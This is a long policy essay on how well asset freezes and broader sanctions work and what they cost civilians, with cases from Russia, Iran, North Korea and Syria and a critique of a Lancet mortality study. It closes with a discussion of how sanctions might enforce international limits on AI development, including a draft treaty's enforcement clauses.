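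Timing may explain part of the disagreement. Ahn and Ludema's data end in 2016, and state help can take years to arrive. Research described in the University of Florida's *Sanctions on Russia's businesses haven't worked* (2023) found that sanctioned firms suffered modest losses at first, then reorganized their subsidiaries, changed suppliers or sought government support. Nigmatulina's study also uses a different comparison group from Ahn and Ludema's. If a state bank lends to a sanctioned arms maker instead of an ordinary manufacturer, the arms maker's advantage over that manufacturer partly reflects the manufacturer's loss. Nigmatulina's figures therefore do not prove that sanctions made their targets richer than they would have been without them.

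The studies agree more about which firms escaped losses. Ahn and Ludema found that strategic firms did, and Nigmatulina found that state-owned firms did especially well. Huynh, Hoang and Ongena, in *The Impact of Foreign Sanctions on Firm Performance in Russia*, studied two decades of sanctions and found that firms connected to businessmen close to Vladimir Putin were unaffected. If the firms closest to the ruling group lose least, average losses are a poor measure of whether sanctions hurt that group as the sender intended.

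Both studies of the Russia sanctions measure firms' losses, and neither traces those losses to owners or rulers. Ahn and Ludema could connect only 24 of the 128 people on the American list to a company, and only six of the 149 on the EU list. The rest were mostly politicians, officials and militia commanders, whose losses would not appear in any company's accounts. About 240 of the 584 sanctioned companies were under limits on long-term borrowing and technology, which are milder than an asset freeze. The results therefore describe targeted sanctions in general better than they describe asset freezes.

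### How rulers pass their losses on

A bailout is the simplest way to move a loss from a firm to the public. Ahn and Ludema report that VTB, a Russian state bank, asked the government for $5.4 billion in capital to offset the sanctions. When the state owns the firm, the public bears the loss with or without a bailout, and the main question is whether the managers keep their jobs.

State contracts can also shield sanctioned firms, though less visibly. About a month after the United States put sanctions on Bank Rossiya, the Russian government made it the only bank serving the country's $36 billion wholesale electricity market. Such a contract may cost the treasury very little, because some bank has to do the work anyway. The loss may fall instead on the bank that would otherwise have had the business. This is one reason to doubt that shielding cost the Russian government as much as Ahn estimates.

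Ahn and Ludema use a model to explain why a government protects some firms and lets others fail. If it needs a firm's product badly enough, it can threaten to nationalize the firm, so it can take the firm's profits in good times but has to cover its losses in bad ones. The government therefore bears the losses from sanctions on a tank factory, while the owner of a restaurant chain bears the losses from sanctions on the restaurants.

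Owners can also hide or reduce their holdings. Both the American and the European rules cover any company in which a sanctioned party holds at least half the shares, so an owner can try to escape them by cutting his stake to 49 percent. This may not help much. Ahn and Ludema found that subsidiaries below the threshold lost about as much as those above it, apparently because banks and suppliers avoided them too.

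A stake in a company is safer from sanctions if it is secret. UT Austin's *Sanctions Against Russians Twice as Effective Since Ukraine Invasion* (2023) describes an experiment in which Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and J. C. Sharman sent about 5,000 emails asking law firms and other company-service providers for shell companies and international bank accounts. Some emails used the names of Russian officials who had been under sanctions since 2012. The results suggest that those sanctions had little effect on providers until 2022, when the invasion of Ukraine drew far more scrutiny, and that for those ten years a sanctioned official could ask for a shell company in his own name with little extra difficulty. However, the experiment only measures how providers answer emails from strangers, and a real official would probably ask through a relative.

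Sanctions can even give rulers new income, as they did in Iraq through smuggling and kickbacks. Asset freezes create fewer opportunities for this because they leave most trade legal, and smugglers can charge extra only for goods that legal traders can't supply.

Rulers' allies can also buy assets that others are forced to sell. The Wall Street Journal suggested in 2006, in an article cited by Draca and colleagues, that American pressure on Iranian banks had weakened firms with no link to the regime and let hardliners buy them. Something similar can happen when foreign companies leave a country under sanctions. They may have to sell cheaply because they are in a hurry and few outsiders can bid, and a government that has to approve the sale can choose the buyer. Getting a factory this way might help offset what a sanctioned businessman loses abroad, such as a house in London.

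### Russian businessmen since 2022

After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze the reserves of Russia's central bank and the assets of many of its richest citizens. The governments wanted these businessmen to press Putin to end the war, as they had wanted after the annexation of Crimea.

There is little evidence on how the freezes affected sanctioned wealthy Russians as a group. Naked Capitalism's *Who Benefits from Russia's War in Ukraine* (2025), a repost of an economic analysis, compares lists of Russian billionaires, which had 123 names in December 2021 and 125 three years later. This suggests that the war and the sanctions did not destroy Russia's largest fortunes. But someone whose wealth fell from $10 billion to $2 billion would still be on the list. The count also includes people who were not under sanctions, and newcomers who profited from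 the war may have replaced others who lost their fortunes.

About a dozen billionaires, roughly one in ten of those on the first list, gave up their Russian citizenship. Naked Capitalism says that they did so to protest against the invasion or to avoid sanctions. Those who wanted only to protect their money may not have opposed the invasion. Whatever their motive, they also gave up much of the influence in Moscow that was the reason for listing them.

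For those who stay, a freeze could discourage dissent. A businessman who loses the use of his foreign money depends more on his Russian assets, and those depend on contracts, loans and permits from the state. He may resent the war more and still be less willing to say so. A sanctioning government could promise to unfreeze his money if he breaks with the Russian government, but he would have to weigh that offer against what the Russian government could do to him and his family. The lack of open revolt doesn't prove that every businessman stayed loyal, since private pressure on Putin would leave no public trace, but it leaves no public evidence of the pressure that the sanctions were supposed to produce.

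### Do freezes reach the people who decide?

Setad, a business group controlled by Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, is the best example for those who think that sanctions on a ruler's firms change his policy. American officials told Reuters that they put it on the sanctions list to push Khamenei back into serious nuclear talks, and he was the one man who could accept a deal. His firms' shares then began to react to news about sanctions. Five months after the listing, Iran signed the Geneva agreement, and in 2015 it accepted limits on its nuclear programme, which gave the United States most of what it wanted.

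Supporters can add that shielding sanctioned firms costs the government money. Ahn borrows an argument from the strategist Thomas Schelling, that a bullet is a good investment if it makes the enemy buy an expensive bulletproof vest. A government that bails out a sanctioned bank has less to spend on its army. A freeze therefore affects a ruler if it forces him to choose between protecting his friends and funding his war, even if his friends' accounts look healthy.

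Sceptics can answer that Setad was under far more pressure than a freeze. Iran had lost oil customers and access to foreign banks, and in June 2013, the month Setad was listed, Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had campaigned for better relations with the world. Draca and colleagues say only that Iran's rulers had a financial incentive to negotiate, and that they can't tell whether it influenced the rulers' decisions. Russia faced mostly targeted sanctions after 2014, and the state protected the firms it considered important. In 2022 Russia still held Crimea and invaded the rest of Ukraine.

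Schelling's argument also depends on who pays for the vest. If a ruler can cover the cost by cutting pensions or squeezing unprotected firms, he may hardly notice it. Ahn himself says that an authoritarian government can shift the harm to the public at will. If it does, a targeted sanction hurts many of the same people as an embargo, though probably less severely.

The sceptics have the stronger case when a ruler has a full treasury. A freeze is more likely to work against a ruler whose money is tied up in businesses that need foreign customers and banks, especially alongside broader measures. To settle the question, we would need to know how much each decision-maker lost after his government had compensated him and how much that money meant to him, but none of the studies measures either. Share prices and company accounts can't show the value of a frozen account that a ruler never meant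 to use, or of a favour that a businessman can no longer do for him.

There is better evidence that rulers find it harder to replace goods than money. After February 2022, Western countries banned the export to Russia of goods that had made up 36 percent of its imports by value. *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin, Nigmatulina and colleagues, 2025) found that Russian firms that had relied on these goods lost 14 percent of their output through 2023. Firms in the military supply chain suffered similar declines, although earlier sanctions had done little harm to strategic firms. A government can lend money to a factory that has lost its bank, but it can replace a foreign machine part only if it finds somebody who will sell one.

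## The return of broad measures and their civilian costs

When asset freezes on named people and firms failed to change a policy, governments often extended sanctions to the target country's banks, then to its oil sales and sometimes its central bank. Each addition named a particular institution or product, so officials kept calling the measures targeted. Together, though, they could hurt ordinary households as much as an embargo.

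### Iran: from a short list to a whole economy

The Security Council's first sanctions on Iran, in December 2006, banned trade in nuclear and missile technology and froze the assets of a short list of people and organizations. The UN measures stayed fairly narrow, but the United States and the European Union went much further. Under an American law from July 2010, foreign banks could lose their accounts in the United States if they did significant business with listed Iranian banks. This was a secondary sanction, a penalty on a third party for dealing with the target. A bank in Seoul could serve an Iranian customer without breaking Korean law, but it risked losing access to dollars, which few international banks can do without.

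At the end of 2011 Congress extended the threat to payments through Iran's central bank, which handled much of the country's oil money. In January 2012 the EU agreed to stop buying Iranian oil and froze the central bank's European assets. Iran's crude exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million in 2013. From February 2013 the United States pressed the remaining buyers to keep their payments in local accounts. Iran could spend that money only on those countries' goods or on food and medicine. The arrangement resembled Iraq's escrow account, but no UN programme used the money to feed people.

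The senders lifted most of these measures in January 2016, after Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme. Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and restored the American sanctions by November. In September 2019 the US Treasury listed Iran's central bank again, this time as a supporter of terrorism, and the usual exception for food and medicine did not apply to that category. Five months later, the Treasury issued a licence that made payments for food and medicine through the bank clearly legal again.

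### The UN sanctions return

The UN resolution that endorsed the 2015 agreement included an unusual procedure called snapback. If a party to the agreement complained of a serious Iranian breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing that vote, and no other member could veto their return. Britain, France and Germany started the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned at the end of September. The EU then restored its ban on Iranian oil and its freeze on the central bank's assets.

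Russia and China maintain that the UN sanctions on Iran no longer exist, and they have been able to weaken them. The Council needed a consensus to appoint a panel of experts to monitor violations, and it did not reach one for a year. Nichols (2026) reports in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* that the two countries vetoed the panel's mandate on 17 September 2026. That same month, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency referred Iran to the Council for failing to meet its reporting obligations. NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access* calls the referral largely symbolic, because Russia and China can veto any new sanctions.

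By then the UN measures were a small part of the pressure on Iran. The United States attacked the country on 28 February 2026 and began a naval blockade of its ports in April, according to Arab News' *US Treasury says moves to isolate Iran's economy are working*. In August it added a campaign called Operation Economic Outcast. The US Treasury's *Treasury Launches Unprecedented Campaign Against Iranian Regime on Economic D-Day* states that the aim is to "sever every economic lifeline" of the regime. The Treasury extended its sanctions powers to the digital assets, technology, gold, aviation and shipping sectors. It also suspended several licences for remittances, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *U.S. Government Announces Operation Economic Outcast Targeting Iran* (2026). By December it had sanctioned 1,700 Iran-related targets in under two years.

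Iranian households have felt the economic strain of the US blockade. Consumer prices in October were 88.7 percent higher than a year earlier, and food and drink prices were 112.6 percent higher, according to official figures cited in Gulf News' *Iran cuts subsidies as US blockade deepens economic crisis*. ABC News' *Iranians face soaring prices for medicine* (2026) reports that some treatments have become hard to find. In November the authorities cut allocations of cheap flour and bread in seven of Iran's 31 provinces, according to Hindustan Times' *A 'Silent War' Grips Iran as Its Economy Strains Under U.S. Blockade*.

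Sanctions are only one cause of this. The naval blockade costs Iran $3 billion to $4 billion a month in revenue, by one estimate. The state electricity company blames fuel shortages on wartime damage to gas fields, and economists blame years of mismanagement. But American officials follow the reasoning of the classical embargo and present the hardship as a result of their policy. After 100 days, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the campaign an "unequivocal success" and cited two-hour blackouts in Tehran and a 30 percent pay cut for government workers (Hindustan Times, *US Treasury secretary hails 'Operation Economic Outcast' campaign against Iran*). He also mentioned that Iran's president had turned down the thermostat in his office.

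So far the theory has failed where Rudolf's account suggests it would. Economic pressure brought Iranians onto the streets in January 2026, and the security forces killed thousands of them. Negotiations have produced offers but no settlement. In June Iran said the US had agreed to release $12 billion, but Washington had not confirmed this (The National, *Iran says agreement reached with US to release $12 billion*, 2026). In September Trump offered to ease sanctions and unfreeze assets in return for nuclear concessions, according to Ravid's *Trump offers Iran economic relief for concrete nuclear concessions* (2026). In early December the Treasury was still promising more sanctions.

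### North Korea: bans on most of what it sold

Individual governments did most of the widening of sanctions on Iran, while the Security Council widened those on North Korea. The Council's first sanctions on North Korea, in 2006, covered weapons, luxury goods and a list of names. After a nuclear test in January 2016, the Council banned North Korean exports of coal and iron, but let other countries buy them for "livelihood purposes" that did not fund weapons. China kept buying large amounts of coal under this exception, so in November the Council capped North Korea's coal exports instead.

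In 2017 the Council extended its sanctions to most of North Korea's exports. In August it banned exports of coal, iron, lead and seafood. In September it added textiles, and in December food, machinery, wood and several other products. It also ordered states to send North Korean workers home within two years and capped the country's refined petroleum imports at 500,000 barrels a year. North Korea's recorded exports fell by more than four-fifths in 2018.

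The Council never called its measures against North Korea a comprehensive embargo, and its resolutions declared that they were "not intended to have adverse humanitarian consequences". Garment workers who had no part in the nuclear programme lost their foreign customers anyway. The December 2017 resolution also banned imports of machinery and metal goods, so an aid group sending a water pump had to ask a committee of the Council for an exemption, as the Iraqi ministry had twenty years earlier.

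The resulting harm is very hard to estimate, because North Korea restricts outside surveys and because in January 2020 it closed its own borders against Covid-19, which cut trade more thoroughly than the UN had. The bans did not end the weapons programme. They have no expiry date, but in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored them, and eleven governments have since set up a monitoring team outside the UN.

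### Russia: freezing a central bank's reserves

A central bank keeps reserves in foreign money to support the national currency and help pay for imports in a crisis. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it had about $640 billion in reserves, and Western governments blocked roughly half of that within days. Lawyers usually call this money immobilized rather than frozen, because the EU banned transactions with Russia's reserves instead of adding the central bank to its asset-freeze list, though the practical effect is much the same.

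The rouble fell sharply. The central bank raised its main interest rate from 9.5 to 20 percent and made exporters hand over most of their foreign earnings. The freeze thus made loans and imported goods such as washing machines more expensive for people in Russia. But Europe was still buying Russian oil and gas, so foreign money kept coming in, and within three months the rouble was stronger than before the invasion. The freeze did not stop the war. Its larger effect has been to give the countries that imposed it control of money that both sides want.

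EU countries hold about €210 billion of the central bank's assets, including some €185 billion at Euroclear, a Belgian depository that keeps securities for other institutions, according to Mediafax's *„Încă nu există o soluție miraculoasă*. Euroclear's chief executive, Valérie Urbain, explained how the securities became cash in an interview summarized in Vedomosti's *Урбен* (2026). The central bank had bought short-term foreign bonds, which normally belong to the client and do not appear in Euroclear's accounts. As the bonds matured, the borrowers repaid them, and Euroclear could not pass the money on. It now holds the cash and owes the same amount to the central bank.

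Euroclear invests the cash, and the return has gone largely to Ukraine. Kyiv Independent's *Russia's legal siege over assets continues* (2026) reports five payments totaling €8 billion since July 2024. The original sum still belongs to Russia. In December 2025 the EU made the immobilization indefinite, so it no longer needs renewal every six months, but the EU borrowed money for Ukraine instead of using the Russian assets. Urbain warned that moving the assets without also taking over the debt to Russia's central bank would bankrupt Euroclear. A Moscow court has awarded the central bank about $249 billion in damages, according to Nakanune.ru's *Глава Euroclear* (2026), and Euroclear refuses to pay.

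### Why one name can affect a whole population

Suppose a wholesaler in Tehran wants to buy €100,000 of insulin from a German manufacturer. No government forbids the sale. The wholesaler earns rials, so he must buy euros, and most of Iran's foreign money comes from oil. If oil sales halve, every importer competes for fewer euros, which raises the price of euros and therefore of insulin. If the sender has also listed Iran's central bank, the manufacturer's bank must check whether the payment involves it and whether an exemption applies. The manufacturer's bank earns a small fee on the transfer and could lose its access to dollars if it makes a mistake, so it may well refuse.

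Oil money also pays teachers and subsidizes bread. Freezing a general's villa doesn't affect those payments, but banning oil sales reduces the money available for everything the government funds. The government then decides who goes without, and it is likely to put the general before the teacher. The number of names on a sanctions list is therefore a poor measure of how targeted the sanctions are, because listing only the central bank can affect more people than listing 500 officers.

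Russia's experience shows that a country can better withstand losing its reserves if it still earns income from abroad, just as a household can survive losing its savings if its wages continue. Iran lost much of its income as well as its reserves.

Senders can reasonably argue that the central bank and the oil company also pay for missiles and soldiers. Sparing both would leave most of the ruler's money untouched, and the earlier evidence on freezes gives little reason to expect much from freezing the rest. But an escrow account like Iraq's could also constrain the government while leaving money for hospitals, if the target agreed to it.

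### What lifting the measures involved in Syria

Broad measures can also outlast the ruler who provoked them. The EU and the United States had restricted Syria's oil trade and its central bank since 2011 and 2012. The Caesar Act, a 2019 American law, also threatened sanctions against foreign companies that helped rebuild the country under Bashar al-Assad. Rebels overthrew him in December 2024, and the new government inherited the sanctions.

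The EU ended its economic sanctions on Syria in May 2025. Trump ended the main American programme on 30 June, but the Caesar Act stayed in force until Congress repealed it that December, a year after Assad had fled. The new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, had once led al-Qaeda's Syrian branch and remained on the UN's terrorism list until the Security Council removed him in November 2025. The EU and the United States kept their sanctions on Assad and his associates, who were no longer in power. A personal freeze has an advantage here because it stays with the person and does not have to be lifted before the country can recover.

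### Do sanctions kill half a million people a year?

After what happened to the Iraqi figures, any large estimate of deaths from sanctions deserves a careful look. The most prominent recent one is in *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot, *The Lancet Global Health*, 2025). The paper estimates that unilateral sanctions caused 564,258 deaths a year from 2012 to 2021, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 368,000 to 761,000. This is similar to some estimates of total deaths from war. The paper defines unilateral sanctions as American or European sanctions on a country that is not also under UN sanctions.

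The study covers 152 countries from 1971 to 2021 and seven age groups, from newborns to people aged 60 to 80. The researchers test whether a country's death rates are higher under sanctions than its own record and the worldwide trend would predict. They adjust for income, girls' schooling, democracy, war and other conditions, and use entropy balancing to give more weight to the unsanctioned countries that most resemble the sanctioned ones.

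They found that sanctions raised the death rate of children under five by 8.4 log points, or about 9 percent, and that of people aged 60 to 80 by about 2 percent. The effect grows the longer sanctions last. For infants, it rose from 5.9 log points in the first three years of economic sanctions to 10 after seven years or more.

The results differ by who imposed the sanctions. When the researchers tested American and European unilateral sanctions together, the American ones had a statistically significant effect on mortality in six of the seven age groups and the European ones in none. None of the 14 estimates for UN sanctions was significant, and six pointed towards lower mortality. CEPR's *Sanctions Are as Deadly as Armed Conflicts* suggests that American sanctions may be deadlier because they often target a country's economy directly. The dollar's role in world banking also gives the United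 States more power over third parties than the EU has.

Rodríguez and colleagues caution against relying on their UN result, because their data cannot rule out a substantial effect. Earlier research summarized in *Direct and indirect effects of economic sanctions on health* found that UN sanctions cut life expectancy by 1.2 to 1.4 years. The new study takes its child mortality data from the UN, so it probably includes the Iraq series revised in 2009, which no longer shows a surge under the embargo. That revision may make UN sanctions look less deadly.

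### Can the study show that sanctions were the cause?

Governments usually impose sanctions on countries that are already in trouble, so death rates might have risen anyway. The researchers checked the three years before sanctions and found no significant rise. This is good evidence against the explanation that conditions were already slowly worsening, but weaker evidence against a sudden shock, such as a coup that ruins the economy and brings sanctions in the same year.

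To deal with this, the researchers looked for a factor that makes sanctions more likely but does not itself affect health. They chose how far a country's UN General Assembly votes differ from those of the United States and Europe, since governments rarely sanction friendly countries. Using only the variation in sanctions that these votes explain, they still found significant effects on newborns and infants, but fewer on the older groups.

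The study's weak point is that countries that vote against the West may also receive less Western help. The researchers report that most of their results hold when they control for trade and economic policy. Aid is a harder problem because governments often cut aid to a country at about the time they sanction it, and the study does not count aid suspensions as sanctions. A separate study described by Stanford University (2025) found that aid sanctions lasting five years or more can cancel out about a quarter of a poor country's progress in reducing child mortality. Some of the deaths attributed to sanctions may therefore be due to lost aid.

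Another warning sign is that sanctions on matters such as travel and military assistance, which should hardly affect public health, were also associated with higher mortality in four age groups. Much of that association disappears when the researchers include economic sanctions in the same test, presumably because the two are often imposed together. The study may also underestimate the harm, because it adjusts for national income and sanctions may kill partly by making people poorer.

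Iraq's falsification is also a reason to check where death rates come from. For many poor countries, the UN relies on surveys for child deaths, and where adult deaths go unrecorded, it often estimates them partly from the child rates. The results for the seven age groups are therefore not independent of one another. One false survey would barely change an average over 152 countries. Widespread exaggeration by sanctioned governments would matter more, but these governments also have reasons to hide deaths, and there is no evidence of another falsification like Iraq's.

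The total of 564,258 deaths is less certain than the finding that sanctions raise mortality, because the researchers applied the average effect to every sanctioned country. They say the total was 3.6 percent of all deaths in those countries, which implies about 15.7 million deaths a year there, more than a quarter of the world's total. That number is hard to reach without China, which has been under American and European arms embargoes since 1989 but traded with the whole world. If China is included, much of the estimated toll may come from a country where sanctions could hardly have caused it.

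The research and its funding came from the Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR), a Washington institute that has long criticized American sanctions, though the researchers say it had no direct role in writing the article. *Beyond national resilience*, a letter to the same journal by Sajadi, Moradi-Lakeh and colleagues (2025), called the evidence compelling. That seems fair for the claim that broad economic sanctions kill children, but the headline number is best treated as a rough extrapolation. The main estimates also group a freeze on ten generals' assets with a ban on oil exports, because both restrict financial or trade dealings, so they do not show how much safer the narrower measure is.

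### Did smart sanctions keep the old harm?

Joy Gordon, a philosopher who has written extensively about the Iraq embargo, argued in her 2011 article "Smart Sanctions Revisited" that reform had changed less than its supporters claimed. She thought targeted sanctions were no more successful than the old trade sanctions and had not ended the damage to civilians. She accepted that better design could solve some of the problems with asset freezes, travel bans and arms embargoes, but argued that others came from conflicts of interest or practical obstacles that it could not remove.

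Lopez (2012), in *In Defense of Smart Sanctions*, replied that these measures had been "more of a pronounced success than Gordon claims". Lopez and Gordon were partly discussing different kinds of measures. The visa ban on Milošević's circle did almost no harm to ordinary Serbs, and for measures like that Lopez is right. Gordon's case is stronger for restrictions on a commodity. Pintor, Suhrcke and Hamelmann's *The impact of economic sanctions on health and health systems* (2023) describes a study of American measures against mines controlled by armed groups in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The measures were aimed at the armed groups, but most people who lived off the mines did not belong to them. The researchers compared places near and far from the mines, inside and outside the affected areas, before and after the measures began. Infant mortality rose, apparently because families near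 the mines lost income.

Events since 2011 also support Gordon, because senders began to use many narrow measures at once. Fourth Freedom Forum's *Time to Recalibrate US Sanctions for Human Rights* describes the original idea as a menu from which a government would choose a measure to fit the offence. It argues that Western leaders have instead imposed the measures "in full combination", causing great economic pain with little political result. Iran is the clearest example. Defenders of smart sanctions can fairly call this a misuse of the tools, but the tools made it easier, since a government can add one bank or product at a time without announcing an embargo.

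The Interlaken, Bonn-Berlin and Stockholm reformers also wrote mainly for the Security Council, while much of the widening of sanctions happened outside it. Gordon's *Introduction* counted fourteen UN sanctions regimes and some thirty American programmes, many of them independent of the UN. The reformers' manuals for the Council can do little about sanctions that the US Treasury adopts alone.

### A standing exemption for aid

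The Council itself responded to the harm in December 2022 by adopting Resolution 2664, with 14 votes in favour and India abstaining. Before then, most sanctions regimes had no general exemption for aid, though the Council had written special ones for Somalia and Afghanistan. Under the resolution, paying for or supplying what humanitarian aid requires does not violate a UN asset freeze. An aid group can therefore pay a port fee to a ministry run by someone on a sanctions list without first asking permission. The exemption covers UN agencies, international organizations, and private aid groups that take part in UN relief plans or have similar links to the UN.

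The exemption had no end date for most sanctions lists, but the Council limited it to two years for the list covering al-Qaeda and Islamic State, where governments feared that armed groups would take the money. In December 2024 the Council made the exemption permanent for that list too.

The exemption applies only to asset freezes, so it did not help the aid group with the North Korean water pump. The ban on machinery is a trade restriction, and the committee still had to approve the shipment. The exemption also does not bind a government that imposes sanctions outside the UN, although the United States and the EU wrote similar exemptions into many of their own programmes.

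Banks can also refuse payments that the law permits. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay American authorities almost $9 billion for handling transactions linked to Sudan, Iran and Cuba. The fee on an aid transfer is too small to justify even a slight risk of such a penalty. When the Council listed North Korea's Foreign Trade Bank in 2017, it exempted UN relief work, but UN agencies soon lost their banking channel into the country. Britain, France and Germany set up a company in 2019 to handle permitted trade with Iran without using dollars. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, before they closed it in 2023.

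These examples date from before Resolution 2664 or concern sanctions it does not cover, so they don't prove that it has failed. It has removed a legal risk for aid groups and the companies that supply them. But when an earthquake struck Syria two months after the vote, the US Treasury issued a special six-month licence for relief payments, even though its rules already allowed most humanitarian aid. This suggests that banks were not confident about the existing exemptions.

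A government that imposes sanctions can also withdraw its own permissions. During the 2026 campaign against Iran, the US Treasury announced in *Operation Economic Outcast Strikes Iran's Global Terrorist Proxy Network* that it would now presume against granting licence requests except in limited circumstances. Food and medicine may remain legal to sell under such a policy, but exporters whose products fall outside the standing exemptions must apply for a licence that officials have said they will usually refuse.

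## Penalizing a state that breaches AI limits

By early December 2026, no international agreement capped the computation a country could use to train an AI model, so there was no limit for sanctions to enforce. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, had agreed only to talk. In September they set up what Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which provide for exchanging views on risks and benefits and for a channel to report AI incidents, but set no limits or penalties.

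In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). After a summit in Shenzhen that month, he said Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That promise concerns the use of AI and does not restrict its development. In Shenzhen, Trump also said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

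Talks at the UN have gone no further. Two days after the summit, a conference in Geneva extended its discussions on autonomous weapons by two years without committing anyone to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Goldberg points out in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that governments also disagree about what makes AI dangerous, especially rich governments with poor ones. A government that doesn't share the fear behind an AI limit would have little reason to join sanctions and stop trading with a state that breaches it.

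Opinions outside government differ widely on what is possible. Martin and Kelly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) that outsiders could verify and audit limits on advanced AI development. Lewis, in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026), calls proposals for a treaty against AI-made bioweapons "disconnected from reality". Nobody has ever sanctioned a state for breaking AI limits, so any forecast of how such sanctions would work has to be inferred from past sanctions over wars, coups and weapons programmes.

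### What a draft treaty provides

One detailed draft agreement does contain a sanctions clause. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards AI far more capable than humans, possibly for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and believe that such AI could cause human extinction.

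The draft bans training any model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. That limit is low, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 already took an estimated four times as many. Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

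Article XI sets out what happens when one party suspects another of a violation. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the accuser can take it to an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, and can ask for an inspection at short notice. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, require the violator to give up hardware, "call for sanctions", or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which range from cyberattacks to airstrikes on data centres. Article XII puts trade and asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before those actions.

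The council could call for sanctions but, unlike the Security Council, could not oblige governments to impose them. Neither article lists possible targets or exempts food and medicine. The rule that sanctions come before force has an exception for "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", and an illegal training run that has already started could easily count as both.

Scher and colleagues would also use sanctions to push reluctant states into joining. Because such a state has broken no promise, the sanctions are harder to present as a response to a breach, and its government can more easily call them bullying. Scher and colleagues cite Iran, Iraq and North Korea as precedents for their enforcement clauses but concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea.

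### Would great powers comply without penalties?

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines a treaty between the NATO countries and China. Finke assumes that unless the signatories can switch off each other's chips, the great powers would be "bound by only minor material factors" and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic, but it fits the record of sanctions on large states. Finke adds that a good reputation is worth more if countries with advanced AI still gain from trading with countries without it, and nobody knows whether they would.

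Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more optimistic because they think enforcement may hardly be needed. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, racing to build it invites a pre-emptive attack, a loss of control over the AI, and a dangerous concentration of power at home. Each government would therefore rather hold back if the other does too. They call this a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does.

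They illustrate this with invented payoffs. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the other side is complying, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so a state should hold back whenever *p* is above one in nine. A sanction that took half a point from any state that raced would lower the threshold to one in 18. The lower threshold hardly matters if inspections already make the other side's compliance fairly likely.

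The argument depends on the payoff for racing alone. If a leader believes that his country would win safely and that winning is worth 12, he does better by cheating whatever the other side does. To deter him when he is sure that the other side will comply, a penalty would have to take away more than 2 points, a fifth of what he gains from mutual restraint. If the points stand for national survival, no asset freeze would be a large enough penalty. Katzke and Futerman themselves write that no realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs when survival is at stake.

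So if leaders think superintelligence will determine who survives, sanctions are either barely needed or far too weak. Sanctions matter more for AI that would bring a large but ordinary advantage, such as faster growth or better cyberweapons, because a government might give that up to keep its trade. Trump's speech in Shenzhen also suggests that at least one of the two crucial leaders does not see the situation as Katzke and Futerman describe it.

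### Whom to list

If governments wanted to freeze assets over a breach, they would have to decide whose to freeze. The table lists plausible targets, based on how officials and companies in other fields hold their wealth. The list can't be firmer because nobody has published a study of what the people behind AI projects own abroad.

| Target | Possible exposure abroad | Purpose of listing |
|---|---|---|
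| Leader and ministers | Houses and accounts, often in relatives' names | Coerce, signal |
| Ministry or state purchasing agency | Bank balances, deposits on orders | Constrain |
| Laboratory executives and researchers | Savings, shares, travel, children at foreign universities | Coerce, signal |
| Chip traders and front companies | Payments on their way to suppliers | Constrain |
| Data-centre owners | Customers, loans, leased equipment | Coerce, constrain |

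A leader who approves a secret training run has probably decided that the result is worth more to him than any property that sanctions could freeze. Putting him on a sanctions list still signals the breach to other governments, but it is the measure least likely to change the project.

Researchers are a more promising target because so few people can do the work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 researchers in total, of whom probably only hundreds are critical. But a visa ban could help the project by keeping those people in the country. It would also conflict with the same draft's offer of asylum to anyone who reports a violation. A sender could avoid this by promising in advance to delist and admit any researcher who leaves the project, although the researcher's family might still be at risk at home.

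Chip traders are easy to replace. A buyer whose company appears on a list can register another, and smugglers keep few records. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), also a MIRI paper, warns that smuggled chips may not show up in the financial intelligence that would otherwise help governments trace them.

Sanctions would probably hurt commercial data-centre owners most, because banks and foreign customers would stop dealing with them within days of a listing. But a company with foreign customers is a risky place to hide an illegal project. A government that planned to cheat would more likely use a military site with no customers, no foreign loans and no assets that other states could freeze.

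### Why a frozen account doesn't stop a cluster

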